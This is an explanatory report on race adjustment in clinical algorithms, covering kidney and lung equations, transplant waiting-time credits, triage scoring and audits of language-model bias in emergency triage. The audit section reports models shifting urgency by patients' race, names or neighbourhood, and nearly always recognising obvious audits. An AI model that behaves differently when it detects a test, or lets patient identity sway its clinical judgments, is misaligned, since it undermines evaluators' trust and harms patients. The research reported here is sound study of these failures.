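| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | 20.8 | 18.0 | 3.8 if Black, 3.4 if not |
| 2021 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 3.6 |

Under the 2009 equation, this man could start his waiting time at a creatinine of 3.4 unless his record listed him as Black. In that case, he had to wait until his creatinine rose to 3.8, and how long that took depended on how fast his kidneys were failing. DocWire News' *Waitlist Eligibility and Racial Disparities in Access to Kidney Transplantation* reports a median potential delay of half a year.

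The 2021 equation removed that difference, but it did not make the estimates right for everybody. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), who developed it in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared estimates with directly measured rates in about 4,000 people. The old equation overestimated Black participants' kidney function by a median of 3.7 points and everyone else's by 0.5. The new one underestimates it by 3.6 points in Black participants and overestimates it by 3.9 in others. The gap between the groups grew from about 3 points to more than 7, and it now favours earlier listing for Black patients. (These medians cover all levels of kidney function, and the errors near the cut-off of 20 may be smaller.)

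So the new equation is less well calibrated by group than the old one. Whether that is a fault depends on what the transplant waiting list is for. The epidemiologist Elaine Ku, quoted in UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing ‘race adjustment’ may improve kidney transplant odds*, found that the race-free creatinine equation may do the most to narrow racial differences in waiting time before dialysis. An equation that also uses cystatin C, a protein in the blood, still left a difference. Other research suggests that kidney disease progresses faster in Black patients and that doctors refer them later, so joining the list slightly early could offset some of these disadvantages.

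Outside transplantation, the change can also deny some Black patients metformin, the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes. Doctors should not give it to patients whose eGFR is below 30, and near that threshold the new equation lowers a Black patient's estimate from about 32 to 29. The National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a group of pharmacy organisations nevertheless urged hospitals in June 2026 to use race-free estimates in medication decisions too.

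### Giving back the waiting time

The transplant network, OPTN, banned race-based estimates for new decisions from 27 July 2022, but people already on the list kept the waiting-time start dates that the old equation had given them. The network therefore required every kidney programme, within a year of 5 January 2023, to find Black candidates on its list whose start dates the old equation had delayed and apply for corrected dates (Poff, 2025, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*). Jazmin Evans, a patient who spoke to Good Morning America, had her start date moved from April 2019 to 2015.

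Khazanchi, Fleishman and colleagues measured the effect in a study published in March 2026. They followed transplant rates from January 2022 to June 2025 and looked for a break in the trend when the policy began. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) gives the main numbers:

- The analysis covered 181,314 candidates, of whom 56,344 were Black.
- 21,119 candidates received a credit. The median was 1.7 years, the longest was 21.2 years, and together they got back 51,061 years.
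- The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then drifted down by 0.1 a month.
- The rate for everyone else did not change significantly. The plausible range ran from a fall of 1.8 per 1,000 to a rise of 0.7, and the same slow decline followed.

By June 2025, 7,484 of the people with credits had received a kidney, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). L. Ebony Boulware, a physician who was not involved, wrote that the findings suggest the policy did not harm patients of other races. That may go slightly beyond the evidence, because a credit moves its holder ahead of other candidates for a limited supply of kidneys. Candidates of other races outnumbered Black candidates 2.2 to one. If every extra transplant for Black candidates had otherwise gone to this larger group, its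 transplant rate would have fallen by about 2.4 per 1,000. The data rule out a drop that large, but not a smaller one partly hidden by a growing supply of kidneys.

The median credit is also more than three times the median delay that DocWire News reports. One likely reason is that a patient ordinarily accrues no waiting time until a transplant centre registers them or dialysis begins, while the credit runs from the old blood test that would have qualified them. The policy therefore compensates for late referral as well as for the multiplier. Late referral was often part of the same harm, since a doctor who saw 23 on the laboratory report had less reason to refer the patient. But a White patient referred just as late gets no credit.

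Many Black candidates got no credit either. The Inquirer reports that fewer than one in three received one, while HCPLive's totals imply 37%. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* suggests why. Of 274 eligible Black patients at one centre, 109 received a credit and 104 could not because nobody could find their old laboratory results. The rest had already received a kidney, left the list or died. Patients without a credit were more likely to have only recent blood tests from dialysis. Some people first learn that their kidneys are failing in an emergency, so they have no earlier tests. The remedy worked best for people who had seen doctors regularly, which is the usual problem with variables that depend on access to care.

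The gain in transplants has since leveled off. Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund told HCPLive that the policy made up for a past injustice, but that getting onto the transplant waiting list remains the harder problem.

### What counts as a normal pair of lungs

The dispute over kidney function was about how to estimate a quantity that a laboratory could measure, whereas a machine measures lung function directly and the dispute is about what to compare the result with.

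Spirometry measures how much air a patient can forcefully breathe out in one second (FEV1). Tall people have bigger lungs, and lung volume falls with age, so doctors divide the result by the volume expected in a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Many laboratories also adjusted for race. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) traces the modern practice to a 1974 study of asbestos workers, which proposed a correction factor of 1.132 between White and Black men. The Global Lung Function Initiative's 2012 equations (GLI-2012) set separate expected values for White, Black, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people.

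In 2022 the same initiative published GLI-Global, which gives each of the four groups equal weight and produces one expected value for everybody. The American and European societies of lung specialists now recommend it for all patients.

Suppose a Black man breathes out 2.8 litres, and that the expected value for a White man of his age and height is 4.0 litres. Using the 1974 factor for the gap between the groups, his result looks like this:

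| Standard | Expected volume | His result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Race-specific, Black | 3.53 litres | 79% |
| Race-neutral | 3.82 litres | 73% |
| White standard for everyone | 4.00 litres | 70% |

The race-neutral row uses Adibi and Sadatsafavi's finding that GLI-Global moves the expected value for Black adults about 62% of the way from the Black standard to the White one. They interpret this as equivalent to assuming that harmful conditions, such as pollution and dangerous work, cause 62% of the racial gap in lung volume and that the rest is a harmless difference. The same group had earlier estimated from a national health survey that such conditions account for 26% of the gap between Black and White adults, though the true share may be higher because the estimate can include only the conditions the survey recorded. If 26% is right, the man's expected volume is 3.66 litres and his result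 is 77%, and GLI-Global makes him look sicker than he is. The 62% figure is a by-product of the decision to weight the four groups equally.

### Who gains and who loses

For the man in the example, a lower percentage can be good or bad news, depending on who is asking.

| Decision | Effect of a lower result on a Black patient |
| --- | --- |
| Diagnosis and treatment of lung disease | earlier |
| Disability payments | higher |
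| Place on a lung transplant list | easier to get |
| Surgery for lung cancer | surgeons may judge it too risky |
| Jobs that require fit lungs, such as firefighting | harder to get |

In *Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations*, Diao, He and colleagues (2024) estimated several effects of removing race from the equations. They applied race-based and race-neutral equations to data on 369,077 people and projected the results to the American population. Under the race-neutral equations, GLI-Global, diagnoses of impairment without blocked airways would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among White people. Annual disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for White veterans. Eligibility for certain jobs would change for about 2.3 million people.

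Surgery is the clearest case of possible harm from removing race correction. In *Clinical Implications of Removing Race-Corrected Pulmonary Function Tests*, Bonner, Lagisetty and colleagues (2023) randomly showed surgeons either the race-corrected or the race-neutral result of the same breathing test for a patient with lung cancer. Of the surgeons who saw the race-corrected result, 79% recommended removing a lobe of the lung, the standard operation, compared with 53% of those who saw the race-neutral result. A patient who is refused the operation may lose the best chance of a cure. But if the race-neutral result is more accurate, some patients accepted for surgery under the race-corrected standard faced more risk than they were told.

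Job screening is another example of this ambiguity. In 1978 the American workplace safety agency required a race-specific factor in lung function tests of workers exposed to cotton dust, so that employers could not use low readings to turn away Black applicants.

Predictive accuracy does not settle whether race should be an input. Diao and colleagues found almost no difference in how accurately the two standards predict illness. Adibi and Sadatsafavi compared both with a deliberately unrealistic standard that expects the same volume from every adult, whatever their age, sex or height. For death within ten years, the AUC was 0.60 with GLI-2012, 0.64 with GLI-Global and 0.79 with the unrealistic standard. That standard is a poor guide to whose lungs are diseased. It probably predicted death best because older people have smaller volumes and die sooner, so results that are not adjusted for age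 partly reflect age.

Calibration by group separates the two standards better. Several studies that Adibi and Sadatsafavi review found that Black and White people with the same raw lung volume have the same risk of death. Race-neutral results give them the same score, while race-specific results can give a Black man 79% and a White man 70% for the same lung volume and risk. Race-specific results do give every group the same spread of scores. If average volumes differ between groups, no standard can provide both equal scores for equal risk and the same spread in every group. Adibi and Sadatsafavi think equal scores for equal risk are right for medical care, but they note that this approach can produce unequal results in hiring and insurance.

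### Why critics want race out

Race is a social category, and a person can belong to more than one. Under the 2009 kidney equation, a man with one Black parent had an eGFR of 18.0 or 20.8 depending on which race a clerk recorded. The data behind the lung equations also rely on imprecise racial categories. At some sites, investigators assigned one racial category to every participant, and the figures for African Americans came only from the United States. Adibi and Sadatsafavi describe a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries in which between 22% and 43% did not find themselves in the categories that existing race-specific tools offer.

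Defenders of race adjustment can answer that a crude variable may still carry information, as age does. But age is a definite quantity, so a small mistake about it makes a small difference, whereas a mistake about race wrongly adds or removes the entire adjustment.

Using race as an input can also build the effects of past neglect into a triage rule. The American Heart Association's score for patients in hospital with heart failure adds three points for anyone recorded as "nonblack", and the Association gave no reason for it. Black patients therefore appear less likely to die, so a hospital that sends its highest-risk patients to a heart specialist will send fewer Black patients than it would if the score ignored race. Hospital records may show that Black patients do die less often. But this could be because those without a regular doctor enter hospital with milder disease that others have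 treated at home, as Plečko and colleagues suspect happens in intensive care. If so, the score would reduce Black patients' access to specialists because some of them already lacked a regular doctor.

In The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025), David Jones, a historian of medicine at Harvard, says that many of the people who made these tools saw race adjustment as a progressive step towards personalised medicine but didn't check carefully enough how the tools worked in practice. Nautilus describes an article in which the paediatrician Joseph Wright and colleagues object to the use of race even in a heart disease calculator that estimates a higher risk for Black patients, which leads to earlier treatment.

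Another objection is that using race offends patients and makes them trust doctors less. Surveys give this limited support. In the 43-country survey, 75% of respondents were comfortable with race as a predictor in medical calculators, and only 13% said that doctors should never use it. In a survey of 1,750 American adults, 80% wanted their doctor to use all available information, including race. But these surveys asked a general question, and most respondents had nothing at stake. Comfort rose to 88% if the doctor explained the reason, whereas patients whose care was delayed by the kidney equation had usually heard no explanation.

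### Why some economists want it in

The strongest defence of using race as a predictor is based on the patient's own interest. In *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2023) consider a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for an illness the patient may not have. They prove that patients of every race benefit on average when the doctor considers race along with the other facts.

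Suppose a preventive drug is worth its side effects for anyone whose risk of disease exceeds 10%. Among patients with identical test results, the risk is 12% in one racial group and 6% in another, and the groups are the same size. A doctor who ignores race would estimate everyone's risk at 9% and treat nobody. Taking race into account would lead the doctor to treat the first group, who would benefit, without changing the second group's care. This argument holds whatever causes the difference in risk, since even if discrimination caused the extra illness, withholding the drug would not undo it.

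This argument applies the inequality from the earlier discussion of more information to race, and it depends on the same two conditions. The first is that the prediction is correct. The kidney multiplier overstated Black patients' kidney function, so the argument does not justify using it. The second is that treating one patient takes nothing from another, which is false when beds are short.

Equality between groups is a separate aim, and it can mean equal treatment rates or equal results. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, points out that a health service cannot achieve both when a treatment works better in some groups than in others. A health service that uses a rule that ignores race still chooses between them, but without noticing.

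Another argument for including race is that it can correct for differences in data quality. *Race Adjustments in Clinical Algorithms Can Help Correct for Racial Disparities in Data Quality* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) used data on 77,836 adults in the American South to predict who would develop bowel cancer. Family history is an important warning sign, but it predicted cancer better for White participants than for Black participants, probably because it is recorded less reliably for Black families. A model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race made the model more accurate for them and raised their share of the high-risk group, who could be offered screening.

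For example, two groups might each have 100 people. In each group, the 20 people who have a close relative with the disease have an 8% risk, and the other 80 have a 2% risk. Records show this family history for all 20 in group A but only 10 of the 20 in group B.

- In A, the 80 people with no recorded family history have a risk of 2%.
- In B, 90 people have no recorded family history. Ten of them have one all the same, which brings the average risk up to 2.7%.
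- A model that ignores the group gives all 170 people a risk of 2.4%.

If screening starts at a 2.5% risk, none of the 170 qualify under the model without group membership. Under the model with group membership, the 90 in group B qualify, including the ten whose family history is missing. Better records would be a better solution, but they take years, and some family history can't be recovered because the relatives have died.

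### The same adjustment in a triage score

Several of these adjustments have opposite effects in screening and ventilator allocation, because screening goes to people at high risk, while a rule that saves the most lives gives ventilators to people with a low risk of dying on them.

The kidney multiplier made Black patients look healthier, which made them lose time on the transplant list. A race term in SOFA would also make Black patients look healthier, because they die less often than the score predicts, but it would raise their priority for care. The usual objection that race adjustment withholds care from Black patients therefore does not apply to it. Miller and colleagues in effect tested such a term when they raised the cut-off for Black patients by two points. Under Pennsylvania's protocol, that change would put a Black patient with a SOFA score of 7 in the top tier, alongside White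 patients with a score of 5.

Correcting for missing records can also hurt the group whose records are missing. In the earlier example of two equally healthy groups, a hospital that knew B's records were less reliable gave all 50 beds to A. Zink and colleagues' correction brings more Black people into screening, but it could keep Black patients out of intensive care if a triage score relied on past diagnoses.

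Including race would also require deciding how much to adjust for it, and the evidence doesn't support a stable number. By Hermsen and colleagues' figures, SOFA's error against Black patients was more than twice as large in Chicago as in St Louis, and Ellen and colleagues found no such error for SOFA-2 in Boston. We would expect this variation if the error comes from differences in access to a family doctor or in the share of patients with existing kidney disease. A hospital that used an adjustment based on another city's patients could easily replace one error with another. Federal rules on race are also an obstacle.

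Using race as a predictor in triage would correct a real error, but the case for it is weaker than the welfare argument suggests. The equity weight suggested by Riviello and colleagues is a separate matter, because it would rest on the view that Black patients have a stronger claim to treatment, not that they are more likely to survive. Measurements of lungs or kidneys can't settle whether that view is right.

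### How far removal had gone by late 2026

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes more and more specialties and institutions giving up race-based tools. The main changes, as Adibi and Sadatsafavi, The Markup and Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026) report them, are these:

| Tool | Position in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
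| Kidney function | race-free equation since 2021, compulsory for transplant listing since 2022 |
| Lung function | specialist societies recommend race-neutral values |
| Chance of vaginal birth after a caesarean | race-free calculator since 2021 |
| Risk of heart disease and stroke | race removed |
| Treatment of high blood pressure | separate advice for Black patients removed in 2025 |
| Treatment of heart failure | race-based guidelines remain |
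| Risk of chest surgery, risk of fractures | societies refused to remove race |

According to Adibi and Sadatsafavi, the two societies in the last row kept race because removing it reduced accuracy too much, and because they judged the loss unfair to underserved patients. The societies' reasoning is close to Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani's argument.

Many other tools have not changed. The Markup cites a March 2025 count of 42 risk calculators, 15 medications, five medical devices, five laboratory tests and one therapy recommendation that still used race or ethnicity. Even where a specialist society has changed its advice, hospitals follow at different speeds. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that adoption of the 2021 kidney equation was uneven five years after it appeared. In New York City, a coalition of health systems called CERCA had removed race from one of its three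 priority tools by the time of its first evaluation. According to the Digital Medicine Society, five of the eight member institutions that chose to work on lung tests were still planning in 2024.

Almost all the measured effects on patients involve kidney care. Besides the national study, the data come from twelve health systems in and around Philadelphia that dropped race from four tools. AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms* reports that 721 patients joined the transplant list or moved up it, and Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024) adds that 63 of them received a kidney during 2023. Neither figure has a comparison group, so some of the 63 might have had a transplant anyway. For lungs, the large numbers are still projections or surgeons' answers about a hypothetical case.

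In July 2025 federal officials stopped collecting race and ethnicity in some of the data behind Medicare's ratings of dialysis centres. This is different from removing race from an equation while keeping it in the records. Each rating compares the deaths at a centre with the number expected among similar patients, and race was one of the factors used to calculate the expected number. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) reports that thousands of centres could now look better or worse with no change in their care. Patients who use the ratings to choose a centre may therefore choose a different one.

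Without recorded race, Miller and colleagues could not have found SOFA's error, and nobody could have restored waiting time to 21,119 people. The transplant network's remedy depends on accurate records of race, because a candidate wrongly registered as White would not get a review. The network's minority affairs committee therefore proposed in 2025 that every programme keep a written procedure for confirming candidates' race.

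## If race is left out, can other variables do its work?

Including race in a triage score could improve the prediction or give extra priority to people whom poverty and discrimination have made sicker. A hospital that leaves race out can look for another variable to serve either purpose, but a variable that serves one may be useless for the other.

### Predicting lung volume without race

The clearest evidence on prediction comes from studies of lung function. The race-neutral standard, GLI-Global, averages across racial groups but does not account for why they differ. In *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations*, Shah, Diao and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the measurements for which race had been a proxy. They used data on healthy people aged 40 to 80 who had never smoked, 156,526 from UK Biobank and 3,367 from NHANES, an American health survey.

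The researchers trained a model on four-fifths of the Biobank participants to predict how much air a person can breathe out in one full breath. They tested it on the remaining fifth and on the Americans. The first version used age, sex and height. Later versions added sitting height (from the seat to the top of the head), then waist circumference, then whether the person was an immigrant. At each step they also trained a version that included race. The table shows the average error for Black participants when race was left out, and how much adding race reduced it.

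| Variables, besides age and sex | UK Biobank: error without race | Reduction from adding race | NHANES: error without race | Reduction from adding race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Height | 0.75 litres | 47.4% | 0.62 litres | 29.5% |
| + sitting height | 0.68 | 42.6% | 0.55 | 20.5% |
| + waist circumference | 0.65 | 40.3% | 0.47 | 0.9% |
| + immigration status | 0.51 | 24.8% | 0.48 | 10.7% |

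These figures imply that in UK Biobank the version with race had an error of about 0.39 litres at every step. Once the model included race, the extra variables barely reduced its error for Black participants. They helped only the version without race, as we would expect if they carry the same information as race.

Sitting height can do some of race's work in estimating lung volume. In the American survey, Black participants were slightly taller than White participants on average (167.1 cm against 166.7 cm), but their sitting height was 2.3 cm less. Lungs are in the trunk, so someone with long legs and a short trunk tends to have smaller lungs than height alone suggests. A model with only standing height therefore overestimates Black participants' lung volume on average. Adding race corrects the average, while adding sitting height adjusts the estimate for each person, including a Black man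 with a long trunk and a White man with a short one.

Race still helps if it carries information the model lacks. Shah and colleagues suggest genetic differences and childhood exposure to smoke or pollution as possible causes of the remaining gap. Once the analysis included height and sitting height, participants' current income, education and exposure to smoke explained almost none of that gap, perhaps because current circumstances reveal little about lungs that finished growing decades ago.

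The last row needs more caution because immigration status was a close stand-in for race in UK Biobank, where 70% of Black participants were immigrants, compared with 4% of White participants. By the paper's counts, about half of all immigrants were not White, compared with fewer than 2% of non-immigrants. This probably explains much of the fall from 40.3% to 24.8%. In the American survey, only 15% of Black participants were immigrants. Adding immigration status there did not reduce the error, and race became more useful again. Among Hispanic Americans, 62% of whom were immigrants, it raised the error from 0.38 to 0.55 litres. A model that leaves out race can still use a stand-in for it, and that stand-in may fail in another country.

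The 0.9% figure is the best evidence that measurements can replace race altogether, but it may overstate how well they do so. The survey had no sitting heights for participants examined in 2007 and 2008, so the researchers estimated them with a model that used race as an input. This may have reintroduced some information about race. Shah and colleagues also doubt that waist circumference belongs in a standard for healthy lungs, because it changes over a person's life.

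Unlike measurements of height, racial categories differ between the two countries, and race transferred badly between them. With height in the model, adding race cut the error for Asian participants by 48.3% in UK Biobank but raised it by 1.8% in the American survey, which included only 89 Asian participants. UK Biobank had no Hispanic category, so the researchers classed Hispanic Americans as "Other", and adding race raised their error by 22.1%.

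In a triage score, the nearest equivalent to sitting height would be a patient's usual creatinine, if the hospital has it on record.

### A neighbourhood index in the score

Some planners use a patient's address to give extra priority for past disadvantage, which better measurements don't do. The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021), a model policy for hospitals, uses the Area Deprivation Index. This index rates areas of about 1,500 people from 1 to 10, based on 17 measures of poverty, education, employment, physical environment and infrastructure. Staff type the patient's address into an online calculator, which takes less than a minute.

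Consider a woman of 52 with a 40% risk of dying in hospital. She has heart failure, but doctors expect her to live for more than a year if she recovers. She is not an essential worker, and her neighbourhood has an index of 9.

| Step | Rule | Her points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of dying in hospital | under 25%: 1; 25–49%: 2; 50–75%: 3; over 75%: 4 | 2 |
| Death expected within a year even after recovery | add 4 | 0 |
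| Front-line essential worker | subtract 1 | 0 |
| Neighbourhood index of 8, 9 or 10 | subtract 1 | −1 |
| Total (lowest goes first) | | 1 |

The neighbourhood rule lowers her total from 2 to 1, so she ties with patients who scored 1 instead of ranking behind them. The policy breaks ties in favour of the younger patient if the age gap is significant, and otherwise by lot. If she and a 75-year-old man from a richer area who has a 20% risk of death both need the last bed, she gets it. The expected number of survivors from that bed falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

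The policy gives two reasons for the deduction. Unjust living conditions cause chronic illness, which raises people's scores, and existing scores overestimate Black patients' risk of death. The index suits the first reason much better than the second. A Black patient in a prosperous area gets no correction for SOFA's error, while a White patient in a poor area gets the deduction even though the error did not affect him. To address the overestimate more directly, the policy suggests using a better calibrated score, LAPS2, which hospitals calculate from laboratory results and vital signs.

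Two other parts of the policy could also favour patients from racial minorities, and so narrow racial gaps, without using race. One is the deduction for essential workers, since front-line workers who caught COVID-19 were disproportionately from minorities. The other is the tie-breaker for younger patients, since patients from minorities were dying younger. The writers did not use race itself because of what they call major legal and political barriers.

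The effect of the neighbourhood point depends on whether a hospital groups its patients. The policy lets hospitals rank people by their exact totals or put them into three groups, with totals of 1 to 3 in the first, 4 or 5 in the second and 6 to 8 in the third. With groups, subtracting one point moves only patients with a total of 4 or 6. The woman of 52 would be in the first group with or without the deduction, but her neighbour with an 80% risk of death would move up from the second group to the first. A hospital that used groups would therefore give the benefit mostly to patients who are unlikely to survive even with a bed.

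A similar problem occurs at the low end of the scale. The policy lists totals from 1 to 8, but a patient with 1 point who lives in a deprived area would have 0 after the deduction. If hospitals count that as 1, the rule does not help disadvantaged patients with the best chance of survival.

### Patients whom the index misplaces

An index for an area of 1,500 people describes an average, and many residents are far from it. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 people in a city live in areas rated 8 to 10, and half of those 300 are poor. Of the 700 who live elsewhere, 15%, or 105, are poor. The deduction would reach 150 of the city's 255 poor people, or 59%. It would also go to 150 people who aren't poor, and some of the beds they gained could otherwise have gone to the 105 poor people the index missed.

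Some patients are particularly easy to misclassify. A homeless person may have no address. Someone who moved last month gets the new neighbourhood's rating, whatever the old one was like. A patient whose area is rated 7 gets no points, while one whose area is rated 8 gets the full point. The cut-off was set at 8 because the link between deprivation and poor health is strongest at the top of the scale.

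Asking about each patient's income, schooling and housing would be more accurate, but the writers judged this infeasible in an emergency. The policy asks for a first triage assessment within about 90 minutes. It also calls for an outside team to check periodically whether triage has produced unintended gaps by race, income or disability. These checks could show whether the index reaches the people it is meant for, provided hospitals record race and income.

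### Should triage try to redress injustice?

Even a perfectly targeted correction would be controversial, and much of the debate took place in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. Tolchin, Hull and Kraschel (2020), in *Triage and justice in an unjust pandemic*, compared triage that saves the most lives with first come first served, equal chances and priority for the worst off. They concluded that triage should not worsen health disparities, but that it is not an adequate way to redress them because that would take broader social change.

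Bruce and Tallman (2021), in *Promoting racial equity in COVID-19 resource allocation*, want triage protocols to confront racial inequity directly. They point out that hospitals whose stated aim is to save the most lives already make exceptions for groups such as front-line health workers, older doctors and pregnant women, and argue that policymakers can do the same for patients of colour. But they worry that reordering a queue by each patient's race would be divisive and hard to implement.

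Bruce and Tallman's argument defeats the claim that triage should never make exceptions, but it doesn't justify this one, since each exception needs its own reason. Tolchin, Hull and Kraschel are right that one point on a triage score will not cure anyone's diabetes, but an inadequate remedy can still be worth having, particularly for a patient who needs a ventilator today. The better argument for their side is that the burden falls on other patients, some just as disadvantaged.

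Their own condition that triage should not worsen disparities may also require more than it seems to. In the earlier example of 100 beds, ranking everyone by chronic illness left the disadvantaged group with two fewer survivors than a lottery would have. The condition requires some correction if the baseline is a lottery, but it may not if the baseline is the health gap that existed before the pandemic.

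A second exchange in the journal began in January 2021, when Schmidt, Roberts and Eneanya criticised New Jersey's framework for allocating beds and ventilators. New Jersey had based it on a model by Douglas White, of the University of Pittsburgh, and Bernard Lo. In their reply, *Promoting equity with a multi-principle framework to allocate scarce ICU resources* (2021), White and Lo shared the critics' aim but said they had claimed "without evidence" that the framework would "compound disadvantage for black patients". They also said that the critics had described only two of its four criteria, the chance of survival and near-term prognosis, and had left out priority for front-line workers and for younger patients. White and Lo thought these two priorities would probably reduce racial disparities.

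The critics answered in October 2021 that new evidence about SOFA strengthened the case for revising unjust frameworks. White and Lo were right that a fair assessment has to count all four criteria, but their claim about the two missing criteria was also a prediction. Its accuracy depends on how many patients tie and how far apart their ages are, which vary by hospital.

Pittsburgh's April 2021 policy had meanwhile moved closer to the critics' position. It added the neighbourhood deduction, which is not among the four criteria White and Lo listed for New Jersey, and included a warning that SOFA was miscalibrated for Black patients.

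### Tools that react to race without a race field

The Pittsburgh score has a list of variables that anyone can read, but a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can read a patient's notes and reply in words, has no such list. The notes may include the patient's name, language or address, and nobody has decided how much each should count. Hospitals are testing these models in emergency departments, where staff assign each arriving patient a level on the Emergency Severity Index, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The sickest patients go first in this system, whereas a ventilator rule designed to save the most lives puts them last.

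In 2026 several research teams tested these models by submitting the same case repeatedly and changing only the patient's background. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, started with 205 real emergency patients, left out those with too little information, and wrote 12 versions of each remaining case, covering two sexes and six racial groups. Race made a statistically significant difference in five of the seven models. The largest gaps were the reverse of the usual pattern in health care. GPT-4o mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average triage level of 2.38 and White men 3.05, so the women would be seen sooner.

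The paper describes White men as the least preferred group in all seven models, but in its table they came last or tied for last in only three. When the researchers told GPT-4o mini to reason step by step, the gap between White men and Native Hawaiian women shrank from 0.67 to 0.23 of a level. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are well behind those available in late 2026.

A model that changes its answer when race is mentioned is not always reacting to race. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, added one line of background to 352 children's cases and told the models to ignore such details. They dropped one of ten models because its answers varied too much from run to run. Among the other nine, adding a line about race or language changed between 5% and 72% of answers. One mid-range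 model, Qwen2.5-7B, lowered the urgency of about 9% of cases when the line described the child as White and 10.5% when it described the child as Black. It raised the urgency of 7% and 8.5% of cases, respectively. Most of this model's reaction was to having an extra line at all. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, also found that certain words shifted a model's estimate of severity whether the wording was positive or negative.

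Neighbourhood mattered more than race in the most stable of Aljohani and colleagues' models, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained further on triage cases. The model lowered the urgency of 18 of the 352 children when the line put them in an affluent area, but of only four when it put them in a deprived one. The Pittsburgh policy openly favours deprived areas, but nobody had told this model to do so.

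Some models also give different answers to identical text. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested five models on 9,346 adult cases. They changed each patient's sex and replaced the first name with one typical of the same racial group, so the audit measured reactions to sex and names, not race. They then repeated the test with the name, age and sex removed.

| Model | Answers that changed when sex and name changed | Answers that changed with name, age and sex removed | Women rated less urgent, for each man rated less urgent (sex and name shown) |
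| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

Without these details, the two versions of a case should be identical, so the changes in the third column are probably random. Gemini was reacting to the patient's identity, and removing it solved the problem. Nemotron's 43.8% is mostly evidence of an unreliable model, although it looks like the worst bias in the table. DeepSeek changed its answers equally often in both tests, but with names and sexes visible it rated the woman less urgent about twice as often as the man. An audit that reported only how often answers changed would have missed that bias.

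The same two researchers took more account of random variation in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a November audit of how models rate patients' pain. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, either stating the patient's race or suggesting it with a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. The opioid results were less precise, and in part of the audit a gap of 20 percentage points was still possible.

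The audit also showed that a single name can create a misleading difference between groups. One model, Gemma 3, seemed to rate every other group's pain higher than White men's. The pattern came from one name, Greg Baker, which drew slightly lower ratings than any other name. The second White man's name did not show the pattern.

When beds are scarce, how a model chooses between patients matters most. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. An earlier test about charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran found that minority applicants had a smaller advantage in ratings than in the earlier test. When models ranked patients for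 triage, the data could not rule out a penalty as large as the earlier one. Being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic detail did. The models nearly always recognised an obvious audit, so their answers may not show how they would treat real patients.

Taking race out of the notes may not remove the most harmful details. Young and Matthews describe an audit by Jarrett and colleagues that compared models' triage decisions with what later happened to the patients. Race, language and insurance caused no harmful change in priority, but homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use did. A hospital using such a model would have to test each of these details separately. An index that needs an address would not help a homeless patient whom the model ranked too low.

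## How can a triage rule that has never been used be tested by simulation?

Researchers can test a language model on thousands of altered cases without affecting anyone's treatment, but testing a ventilator rule on real patients would mean refusing ventilators to some of them. The Society of Critical Care Medicine reviewed the evidence on allocating intensive care and rated its certainty low or very low on every question, partly for lack of direct studies in crisis conditions (*SCCM guidelines for allocation of critical care resources*).

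In a trial, some hospitals would follow one triage rule and some another, and researchers would compare deaths. Outside a shortage, this would be indefensible because hospitals would deny patients ventilators that were available. In a real shortage, some patients go without whatever the rule, so the objection is weaker, but there is little time to organise a trial. At the New York City hospital system that Walsh and colleagues studied, patients were using only 28% of the ventilators two weeks before demand reached the level at which rationing would have begun.

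A trial also couldn't show whether a ventilator would have saved a patient who was refused one and died. Every patient in the New York records got a ventilator, so researchers can pick out the people a rule would have refused and see how many left hospital alive.

### From hospital records to a simulated shortage

In May 2026 Walsh and colleagues described a computer platform that does this for eight rules. It works in six steps.

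1. Collect the records. The platform uses 2,365 adults who were on ventilators in the hospital system between March and June 2020. It has their daily SOFA scores, illnesses, occupations and addresses, and whether they left hospital alive.
2. Make the patients arrive. Each one needs a ventilator from the date on which they really needed it.
3. Cap the supply. The hospitals had 263 ventilators before the pandemic. The shortage starts when patients need more than 250 (95% of them) and ends after two days in a row with ventilators to spare. At the real peak, patients were using about 350.
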